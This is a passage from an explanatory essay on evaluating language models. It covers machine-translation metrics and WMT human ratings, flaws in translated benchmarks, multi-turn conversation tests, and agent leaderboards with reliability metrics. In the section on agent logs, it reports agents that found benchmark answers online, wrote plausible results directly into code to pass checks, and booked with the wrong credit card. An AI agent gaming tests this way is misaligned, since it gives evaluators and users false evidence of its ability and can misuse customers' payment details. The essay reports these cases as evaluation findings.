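COMET is trained on translations that people have rated. A multilingual language model turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a small network calculates a score from them. Training adjusts the system until its scores come close to the human ratings. COMET can then treat "will visit" and "is going to" as nearly the same in meaning here, which BLEU can't.

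Google's MetricX also learns from human ratings and can work with or without a reference. CometKiwi, a version of COMET, never uses one. xCOMET also marks likely errors in the translation. LLM judges can evaluate translations from a written instruction, without special training on ratings.

All these metrics depend on the examples used to build them. A metric trained on the obvious errors of older systems may miss the subtler errors of newer ones, and it has little training data in languages where few people have rated translations.

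### How people mark errors

WMT uses two human rating methods. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error, classify it by type (such as mistranslation or grammar), and label it minor or major. A formula then adds up the penalties. If a minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5, a paragraph with two minor errors and one major error gets 7 penalty points.

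Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without classifying them, then rate the whole passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make their ratings more consistent than if they had only read the text.

Human annotators disagree a good deal about translation quality. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had all the annotators for a language pair rate the same set of translations. The average correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.17 for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. Averages over hundreds of passages are more dependable because many individual differences cancel out.

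The evaluation method also affects how systems rank. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several human protocols and metrics, finds that they rank the same systems inconsistently, and argues that any single score favours some aspects of quality over others. In its data, machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, but they are not necessarily better on other qualities a reader might want.

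### How closely metrics follow human ratings

WMT runs a separate contest for metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reprints results from the 2026 contest for eight language directions and adds TransRubric, the company's own LLM-based metric. In the table, "single texts" shows how well a metric predicts which of two translations of a text people rated higher, and by how much. "Whole systems" shows how well the metric's comparison between systems matches people's.

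| Metric | Single texts | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, as submitted to the contest | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (gemba-poly) | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
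| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

Every metric is better at comparing systems than at comparing single translations. The recent LLM judges clearly lead, even though they worked without references. But the judge based on the older Llama 3.3 has a lower average than chrF, COMET22 and spBLEU, although the *Hy-MT3* report states that all LLM-based metrics clearly beat the conventional ones.

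It is also surprising that chrF, which only counts matching character sequences, had a higher average than the trained COMET22. The references may have helped chrF. WMT (2026) describes them as machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and checked. They keep much of a machine's wording, so good systems are more likely to share character sequences with them. COMET22 also dates from 2022, and systems have changed a great deal since.

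The Tencent team also compared TransRubric with human annotators. Ten professional annotators with English degrees rated 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. TransRubric's scores varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs. These figures measure different things, because the first reflects disagreement among ten people and the second reflects one program's consistency across repeated runs.

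TransRubric agreed with experts' final scores on which of two translations was better in only 59.9% of cases, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator and about 50% for random guessing. The experts had based their scores on the annotators' own ratings, which should have raised the annotators' agreement with them. When good translations differ this little, a small lead on any metric is weak evidence of which one a customer would prefer.

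### Rankings by machine and by people

WMT's general translation contest uses new texts every year. In 2025 it covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of the systems, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online services. The texts included news, social media posts, speech transcripts and fiction. Most were from early 2025, which reduced the risk of contamination, and they were originally written in the source language. Text that is itself a translation tends to be easier to translate, which had led to false claims that machines translated as well as people.

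To make the test harder, the organisers used a program to predict which news, speech and social media texts would be hardest to translate, and kept those. People rated systems for about half the language pairs, and the rest had only automatic scores.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, did best in the human evaluation, beating the other systems in 14 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the strongest entry in the category that restricted models and training data.

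Human translations were in the top group, whose members the ratings couldn't reliably separate, for only six of 15 language pairs. This result applies to particular translators and a method that counts errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that the way people work can matter a lot. Its automatic metric gave machine translations that people had corrected an average rank of 1.3, and translations that people wrote from scratch 13.3. The corrected translations may be more polished, or the metric may favour machine-like wording. The researchers note that only human ratings can settle this.

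The automatic metrics also often gave conflicting scores. Kocmi and colleagues sorted each metric's scores for a paragraph into ten bands, from the worst systems to the best. In 24% of cases, the highest and lowest bands for the same translation were at least six apart.

### Tuning a system to its metric

Translation systems can use metrics to choose their output. In one method, called reranking, the system generates many translations of a passage, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This usually improves the translation, but it makes the same metric unreliable for measuring the improvement.

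Suppose ten candidate translations differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric's errors also have a standard deviation of 3 points. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring candidate will on average score about 6.5 points above the mean, but only about 3.3 of those points reflect better quality. The rest is metric error, because picking the highest score favors translations whose scores are too high. A competing system that produces only one translation does not gain from this selection.

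Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned of this bias in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, before the human ratings were in. Their automatic ranking averaged five metrics: MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two LLM judges. The judges were supposed to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank with the older metrics. But some participants had already used the judges' instructions to generate training rewards, so combining several metrics gave less protection against the bias than it seemed to.

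The automatic ranking also determined which systems people would rate, usually 18 per language pair. A system that the metrics underrated could therefore be left out of the human evaluation. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate all submitted systems except obviously bad ones.

Translation systems have since begun to use LLM judges for reranking. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of translations, has language models compare them in pairs and submits the one with the most wins. In the paper's tests on the 2025 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each translation separately. If evaluators then use similar judges, the scores will again favor systems that selected their output this way, even though the metrics are better.

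The *Hy-MT3* results show how much the choice of judge matters among leading models. The Tencent team wanted a metric that would measure progress and guide development. For the main comparison, TransRubric averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. The researchers also report scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric that here uses an open OpenAI model. The table shows averages over four translation benchmarks. The first four models reason before they translate, but Hy-MT3 doesn't.

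| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 88.50 | 81.87 |

The top four appear in reverse order under GEMBA. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first on the metric for which it is one of the two judges and fourth on the other. The gaps under GEMBA are tiny, so this doesn't prove that the model favours its own translations. But the table gives no good reason to call any of the four the best translator.

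There is firmer evidence that general language models now translate better than at least some dedicated services. On the WMT26 texts, Microsoft Translator scored about 67 on both TransRubric and GEMBA, while GPT-6.1-Sol scored 89 and 82, respectively. A general model also ranked first in the 2025 human ratings.

### What isolated sentences leave out

HELM Lite tested translation one sentence at a time, which can miss inconsistencies between sentences. English "you" can become the formal "Sie" or the informal "du" in German. Either may be correct in a single sentence, but a business letter that switches between them looks careless. If "agreement" is translated in two different ways in a contract, readers may wonder whether it refers to two documents.

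In WMT's 2025 contest, systems therefore received whole documents, including two chapters of a story with about 9,900 words in total. Annotators using ESA saw several paragraphs at once. For the two language pairs rated with MQM, however, the organisers limited each task to 12 source sentences to avoid tiring the annotators, and treated pieces of a story as separate documents. Those annotators would probably not notice if a character's nickname changed between chapters.

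Fiction scored higher than any other kind of text for most languages, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues. Their possible explanations are that they had not selected the stories for difficulty and that annotators looking for errors may give a high score to a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice. Speech was usually the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes.

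For 2026, WMT considered testing whether systems follow instructions about formality, use a glossary, preserve the structure of a web page or data file, and reproduce an emotional style such as "yuhuuuuuu". The conference programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, also includes a separate contest on terminology. According to the title of the contest's results paper, "the hard part is finding the terms, not using them". A test that supplies a glossary would miss that difficulty.

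Such details can decide whether a translation is usable. Software for video games contains placeholders and formatting tags, and a single broken tag can crash the game, although it barely changes a BLEU score. A model with high benchmark scores can also make frequent mistakes. Tencent's previous model, Hy-MT2, scored 92 out of 100 on TransRubric for translation between English and 31 other languages, not counting Chinese. An automatic analysis of Hy-MT2's translations of 5,000 samples from real use found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them and missing or added content in 21%.

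### Languages with little text

The worst result at WMT 2025 was for translation from English into Maasai. The best system's average human score was 11.5 out of 100, while the best systems for the other 13 language pairs rated with ESA scored 82 to 94.5. Different annotators score different languages, so small gaps between languages mean little, but this gap is far too large to explain that way. Bhojpuri, an Indian language that is also low-resource, had the highest score, so the "low-resource" label doesn't predict how well a model will do.

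Automatic scores are least reliable in these languages. The organisers used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, for Maasai and Bhojpuri because nobody had established that the trained metrics worked for them. Scores from different LLM judges also differ more. For GPT-6.1-Sol, TransRubric and GEMBA gave 95 and 92 for translation between English and 31 widely tested languages, but 92 and 72 for translation between Mandarin and five other languages (Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese). These figures don't show whether the model translates the second group nearly as well as the first or much worse.

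Some systems produce text in the wrong language. In 2025, several put Hindi into their Marathi translations or wrote Kannada partly in the Hindi script. Others copied long stretches of the English source. Automatic checks for the wrong language also make mistakes, and the one at WMT often misidentified Serbian in Latin script as Croatian.

Developers can improve translation quickly once they decide to support a language. On 64 languages that Hy-MT2 did not support, its largest version scored 64 on TransRubric for translation to and from Chinese, and its successor scored 92. An average over languages that a developer already supports does not reveal such gaps.

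### Answering translated exam questions

Suites that claim to test many languages usually use exam questions. For example, a model reads a multiple-choice question in Latvian and answers with a letter. This tests whether the model understands Latvian and knows the subject, but not whether it can write Latvian well.

Questions in multilingual benchmarks are often translated from English. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 benchmarks that require models to generate text in several languages and found that only four had been created directly in those languages. Translated questions also keep the cultural focus of the originals, so a model tested in Arabic may be asked about US foreign policy.

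Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, checked one such collection, EU20. It consists of five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL put into 20 European languages. They found several kinds of damage:

- **Missing answers:** 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. The software had trouble with options that were fragments of sentences.
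- **Unequal examples:** In ARC, the science test, the worked examples for the translated versions mixed easy and hard questions. The English version matched the examples to the level of the test, so its scores aren't fully comparable with the others.
- **Leaked answers:** HellaSwag's worked examples came from the test questions themselves. The chance of seeing the question being tested was only about 0.1%, so this could raise a score by at most 0.08 points.

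The researchers repaired the faulty entries and released a corrected version. They also estimated translation quality with xCOMET. The median score was 0.97 or 0.98 for ARC in every language, but between 0.42 and 0.65 for HellaSwag. A second check, in which a language model marked individual errors, also found more mistranslations in HellaSwag.

The exact figures should be read with caution. xCOMET gave lower scores to longer texts, and HellaSwag's texts are the longest. HellaSwag's wrong answers are also deliberately implausible, so a faithful translation of one may look like a bad translation. In WMT's 2026 contest, xCOMET also followed human ratings less closely than chrF did.

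Quality also differed between languages, with a typical score of about 0.87 for German, Danish and Swedish but 0.75 for Latvian. A model's lower exam result in Latvian may therefore come partly from worse translations of the questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of properly translated questions correctly but has to guess among four options when the translation has ruined the question. If 5% of the Latvian questions are ruined, its score falls to about 87%, even though its Latvian is no worse than its German.

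### How translated prompts can favour a model

Translating prompts can also change the result of comparing two models. Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 prompts that people had written in five languages, translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o judge the answers of two small, older models. Aya Expanse 8B's win rate was 0.18 higher than Gemma 2 9B's with the original prompts and 0.32 higher with the translated ones.

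Kreutzer and colleagues describe the larger lead as an average, but it matches the result for only one of the four translation systems they tried, Aya Expanse 32B. That system is a larger relative of the winning model and increased the lead by 0.14, while Google Translate increased it by only 0.02. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a poor or related translator can favour one model and a good one may introduce little bias.

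Their other lessons from translation research are less open to dispute. In a comparison of Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B in 23 languages, Aya's results ranged from a 0.93 lead in Hebrew to a 0.21 deficit in English. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to establish the difference between the models, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. Most of the test sets they surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language.

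An average over languages can hide differences between them. On translated MMLU questions, Mixtral 8x7B ranked first across all the European languages tested, but third across those with fewer than 10 million speakers, where Mistral NeMo ranked first. The second ranking would be more useful to a Slovenian company, and results for Slovenian alone would be more useful still. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend writing prompts in the target language, testing for statistical significance and reporting results separately for groups of languages.

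### HELM Arabic

Stanford's December 2025 Arabic leaderboard follows some of this advice by including Arabic school exams and a human translation of MMLU. Mai and colleagues also labelled the answer options with Arabic letters, as an Arabic speaker would expect. They gave the models no worked examples, because all the models could follow instructions. They used at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each part of a benchmark so that large parts would not dominate the score.

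The best model with downloadable weights was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which averaged 0.786. Four of the top ten were open multilingual models like it. Open models trained specifically for Arabic did worse, but Mai and colleagues point out that the newest of them was more than a year old. The results therefore don't show that specialising in Arabic is a mistake, especially as Arabic.AI's LLM-X came first.

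For the leaderboard's first six months, some questions in two benchmarks were also missing the passage they refer to, because a bug had removed it from the prompt. The average scores did not make this obvious. Stanford corrected the bug in June 2026, and some scores changed slightly.

### Does specialist evaluation fill the gap?

Translation researchers could reply that only the general suites have these problems. WMT has run translation contests for 20 years, with new texts, professional annotators and regular checks of its own metrics. On this view, a general suite doesn't need to repeat that work, and a single BLEU score from old sentences adds almost nothing to it.

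For translation between well-covered languages, this is largely right. A company that needs English documents in Czech or Japanese should start with WMT's human ratings, and a general leaderboard could simply report them. But the contest is annual, while developers release models every few weeks. In addition, all the language pairs in 2025 started from English, Czech or Japanese, and none had English as the target, so a company that wants to read Korean contracts in English would find no direct result.

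The reply is weaker for writing that isn't translation. When an Arabic speaker asks a model for a letter, annotators have no source text to check it against, and the reader cares about tone and local custom as much as accuracy. WMT has begun to cover such tasks in a separate contest on following instructions in many languages. The title of its 2026 results paper, "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots", gives a negative verdict on one part of the field.

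## Evaluating conversations and multi-step tasks

People using a chat assistant often start with part of a request and add the rest later. A suite that sends one prompt and grades one answer can't show whether the model asks about missing details, whether it recovers from a mistake, or how much work the user has to do. It also misses the consequences of an agent's actions. An agent that books the wrong flight before the right one may end with a correct message even though the customer has paid for two tickets.

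### People working with a model

HELM left dialogue to a companion study with real users, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The study covers 1,015 sessions with four models, all long superseded. People chatted about a social situation, answered quiz questions, solved crosswords, summarised texts or wrote metaphors.

Lee and colleagues classify their measures by whether they concern the final output or the process, whether they come from the user or an outsider, and whether they concern quality or preference. For example, the number of queries a user sends is a measure of the process, and the user's enjoyment is a preference. Ordinary benchmarks cover only one of the eight possible combinations, an outsider's measure of the output's quality.

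In the quiz, 342 people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half of them with a model's help. They could ask the model anything, as often as they liked. In the crossword task, 350 people worked on a puzzle for about half an hour.

| Model | Quiz: correct answers | Quiz: helpfulness (1–5) | Crossword: correct letters | Crossword: helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci (OpenAI) | 69% | 4.60 | 63% | 3.14 |
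| Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 54% | 3.26 | 56% | 2.20 |
| TextBabbage (OpenAI) | 52% | 3.84 | 47% | 2.27 |
| Davinci (OpenAI) | 48% | 3.52 | 55% | 1.92 |

TextDavinci was the best partner in both tasks. Users rated TextBabbage second for helpfulness in both, but its crossword users got the fewest letters right. On one puzzle, even TextDavinci's users did significantly worse, though they found the model helpful. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident misinformation misled them.

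The model that was most accurate on its own did not always help users the most. On the nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate model by itself, but its users tied for the highest score. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate alone and Jumbo the least, yet people scored higher with Jumbo than with Davinci. Each subject had only six questions, so chance may explain part of this, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals occurred in a minority of cases.

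One possible reason is that people used the models to look up facts instead of asking for the answer. They also changed their approach as they learned what worked. One Davinci user found that typing the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", worked better than asking a question.

Different measures of user effort can favor different models. In the metaphor task, TextDavinci's suggestions needed the fewest edits, but Davinci's users spent less time and sent fewer queries.

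### Requests that arrive in pieces

Studies with people are slow, so Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one example, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only twelve.

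Each of 15 models received the request in three forms: the original, the pieces one at a time, and all the pieces as a list in a single message. The list shows whether the rewriting itself made the task harder. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, now an old model:

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
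| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when models received the pieces one at a time, but by only about 5% when they received them all at once. These are relative declines, so a drop from 26.5 to 13.3 counts as 50%.

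Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to see what kind of failure caused the drop. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model that always succeeded now succeeds only 60% of the time. If it fails the same 40% of instructions on every run, its average aptitude falls from 100 to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves each instruction in six of its ten runs, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises to 100.

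The real results were closer to the second case, with aptitude falling by 16% and unreliability more than doubling. The models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then built on their wrong answers. Repeating all earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with the original request. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation with everything in one message.

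The simulated conversations are artificial because the user reveals at most one piece of information per message and nobody tells the model that more is coming. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that the test is lenient in other ways. The user always supplies all the information in the end, and the best answer in the conversation counts, so the model gets several attempts. The 39% is best read as a stress-test result, and it doesn't measure how much worse an average conversation goes.

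Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models misread what the user wants and have not lost any ability. A training experiment in *Found in Conversation* (2026) fits this view. It raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 44.7% to 71.7% on requests given in pieces. The training examples taught the model to wait for enough information before answering, and examples it wrote itself worked almost as well as those from GPT-4o mini.

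### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the drop depended on the task and the model, and models that did better with the full request did not necessarily lose less. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its last answer again, scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. A model's earlier replies can therefore lower its score, but the average effect is small, perhaps because those replies also contain useful work.

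Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the drop may have shrunk further.

*CypherTurn* (2026) shows that relying on a model's own earlier work can also change a ranking. It has 721 sessions, each with about eight linked questions to a database, such as which students take certain courses and then what their average grade is. In one version, the model is given a correct record of the earlier turns. In the other, it has only its own earlier work and must also find out how the database is organised.

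With the correct record, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at 64.7% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked fourth at 57.2%. Without it, Claude fell to 40.2% and Gemini ranked first at 43.2%. Even with the correct record, Claude got every question right in only 33 of the 721 sessions. The grading is strict, since a query fails if a column has the wrong name, so some of these failures would matter little to a user.

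### The parts of an agent test

An agent test has more parts than a test of a model's answers. Suppose the task is to move a passenger to a cheaper flight. The environment is a copy of the airline's booking system, and the agent's actions change it. Software often called a scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. The budget limits the time, money, tokens or steps the agent can use. The grader might check only the final booking, or also whether the agent charged the right card.

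A score applies to this whole combination, but developers often describe only part of it when they publish a score. McFadyen and colleagues tabulated the limits that developers reported with their agent scores, and many cells are blank. For example, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 gave a SWE-Bench Pro score without stating a limit on tokens, steps, time or cost.

### Accuracy beside cost

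*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include several of HELM's creators, applied HELM's idea of testing models under the same conditions to agents. It covered nine models and nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service, with more than one scaffold on some benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the nine models with the same scaffold.

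HAL, as the leaderboard is called, lists the cost of running each agent beside its accuracy. These examples come from its website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*:

| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o3 with tools | 9.2% | $111.11 |
| | o4-mini without tools | 9.2% | $1.74 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | GPT-5 with SeeAct | 42.3% | $171.07 |
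| | Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577.26 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | o3 with Browser-Use | 38.8% | $15.15 |
| | GPT-5 with Browser-Use | 35.2% | $41.69 |

An accuracy ranking would show the two SciCode agents as equal, although one costs 64 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the agents that offer the best accuracy for the money (the Pareto frontier). The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven.

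Their frontier also includes mixtures of agents, which makes it harder for a single agent to be on it. Suppose one agent scores 20% for $10 and another scores 60% for $50. Sending half the tasks to each would score 40% for $30. A third agent that scores 35% for $30 is therefore off the frontier, although neither of the others is both cheaper and more accurate. This is one reason why, on average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier.

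Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, so Kapoor and colleagues report token counts as well as dollar costs. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier once when they measured cost in dollars and three times when they counted tokens.

According to the paper's abstract, more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. But the detailed results show that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, so that majority includes ties.

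### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the agents' logs for shortcuts and errors. In eight AssistantBench runs, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. In other tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks. Some used the wrong credit card to book a flight. An agent that leaks a user's card details and one that declines to answer would both score zero on an ordinary web benchmark, although customers would consider the leak worse.

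Other failures were partly due to the test environment. In about 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The researchers also found in the logs that one scaffold for an airline test contained examples from the test itself, and they discarded that scaffold's results. They checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which shows how often a flag was correct but not how many problems the search missed.

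CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce published research, shows how much the scaffold and the grader can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, far higher than with the one HAL had used. After people corrected grading errors, the score rose to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

Princeton University has since paused adding new models to HAL, which makes the leaderboard a poor guide to current agents, though it is still a good example of how to report agent results. The team now focuses on reliability.

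### Succeeding more than once

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs may solve the same 80% of tasks every time, or it may solve each task in 80% of its runs. In the first case, a user can learn which tasks not to give it. In the second, the chance that it solves a given task five times in a row is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes metrics for consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs on a task, the consistency of the outcome is

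$$\text{consistency} = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is 1 when an agent succeeds in all five runs and 0.36 when it succeeds in four. It is also 1 when all five runs fail, so it makes sense only alongside accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* applies this and other reliability metrics to 15 agents on two benchmarks. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.83 of the agent ranked first for reliability.

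Predictability covers calibration and whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions, such as a failing tool, divided by its normal accuracy. This ratio compares two averages, so unlike HELM's worst-case score, it doesn't fall when individual answers change but average accuracy stays the same.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. The second most reliable agent has a safety score of 0.97, even though it broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, with medium severity on average. The tracker's overall scores match the average of the other three dimensions, so safety seems to have no effect on the ranking.

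In the latest update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, which requires web searches. The team also had to correct its consistency formula, which had given 0 to every task with mixed results, and its GAIA setup, which had let agents open a folder that contained the answers.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can keep them under control. The tracker has no column for either.

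### Does a score predict performance in use?

Even a table with all these metrics describes only how agents behave in tests. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, 2026) argue that a leaderboard is useful to the extent that its ranking holds in new situations, which they call predictive validity. They propose checking the ranking on new items from the same benchmark, on a different type of task (say, hydraulic pumps instead of chillers), and on reworded requests with irrelevant details added.

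Patel and colleagues take their main evidence from a competition in which 149 teams worked on maintaining industrial equipment. In the planning track, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams correlated at 0.69. In the execution track, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive. They call this result only suggestive.

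*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper with no new experiments, but it usefully lists results that would refute its position, such as correlations of 0.85 or more between the rankings. However, chance alone can push a correlation below 0.85 when a test is short or the teams have similar scores. To show that rankings fail to transfer, the researchers would need to compare the correlation on new types of task with the correlation between two random halves of the same test.

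They also propose a score for each agent $c$:

$$PV(c) = \alpha \, \bar{Y}_c - \beta \, \sigma_c - \gamma \, \text{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is its average score, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies between the checks, and $\text{IQR}_c$ is the spread of the middle half of its scores. The weights have not yet been set. The last term can penalise the wrong agent if tasks are scored only as pass or fail. An agent that passes 60% of them has a spread of 1, while one that passes 20% has a spread of 0 because the middle half of its results are all failures, so the term would penalise only the better agent.

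A more basic problem is that all three checks compare one test with another. A hidden test can reveal contamination or tuning, but it doesn't show whether an agent is useful in a factory.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In October 2025, the best models, now old, were approaching the experts in the quality of the finished work. Giving a model more context, reasoning effort or supporting software improved its results, so GDPval scores also depend on the whole set-up. AA-Briefcase, part of the Artificial Analysis index, tests agents on long business projects.

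Realistic tasks make a score more relevant, but they don't establish that it predicts performance in use. Testing that would require giving several agents to working teams and comparing the benchmark's ranking with measures such as the share of work the teams accepted and the hours they spent on corrections. Lee and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind using a quiz. Their results suggest that the model that scores best without users is often, but not always, the best partner for them. But the study covered four early models and can't show how well today's benchmarks predict professional work.

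### What a table for agents would need

A buyer needs at least five figures: how often an agent succeeds, how reliably it does so over repeated runs, what it costs, how long it takes and how often it does harm. If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and causes a loss $L$ when it fails, the expected cost per task is

$$c + (1 - p)L$$

Suppose agent A costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while B costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a failure costs $10 to fix, A is cheaper, at $2.50 per task against $4. If a failure costs $50, B is cheaper, at $8 against $10.50. The two are equal when a failure costs $25. Because the cost of a failure, $L$, might be a few cents when an agent gives up and thousands of dollars when it deletes a customer's records, a single failure rate is not enough for this calculation.

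| | HAL | Reliability Tracker | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | yes | yes |
| Reliability over repeated runs | no | yes | no, but it averages repeated runs on some tests |
| Cost | yes | only how much resource use varies | not in the total |
| Time | no | no | not in the total |
| Harmful side effects | only in the study of the logs | yes | no |

HAL and the tracker together cover everything except time. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure time because they ran hundreds of tasks at once, which can cause delays a normal user would not experience. Testers could time a smaller sample of tasks one by one. HELM's 2022 method of estimating speed on standard hardware would not be enough for agents, because they also spend time waiting for websites, programs and the user's replies.
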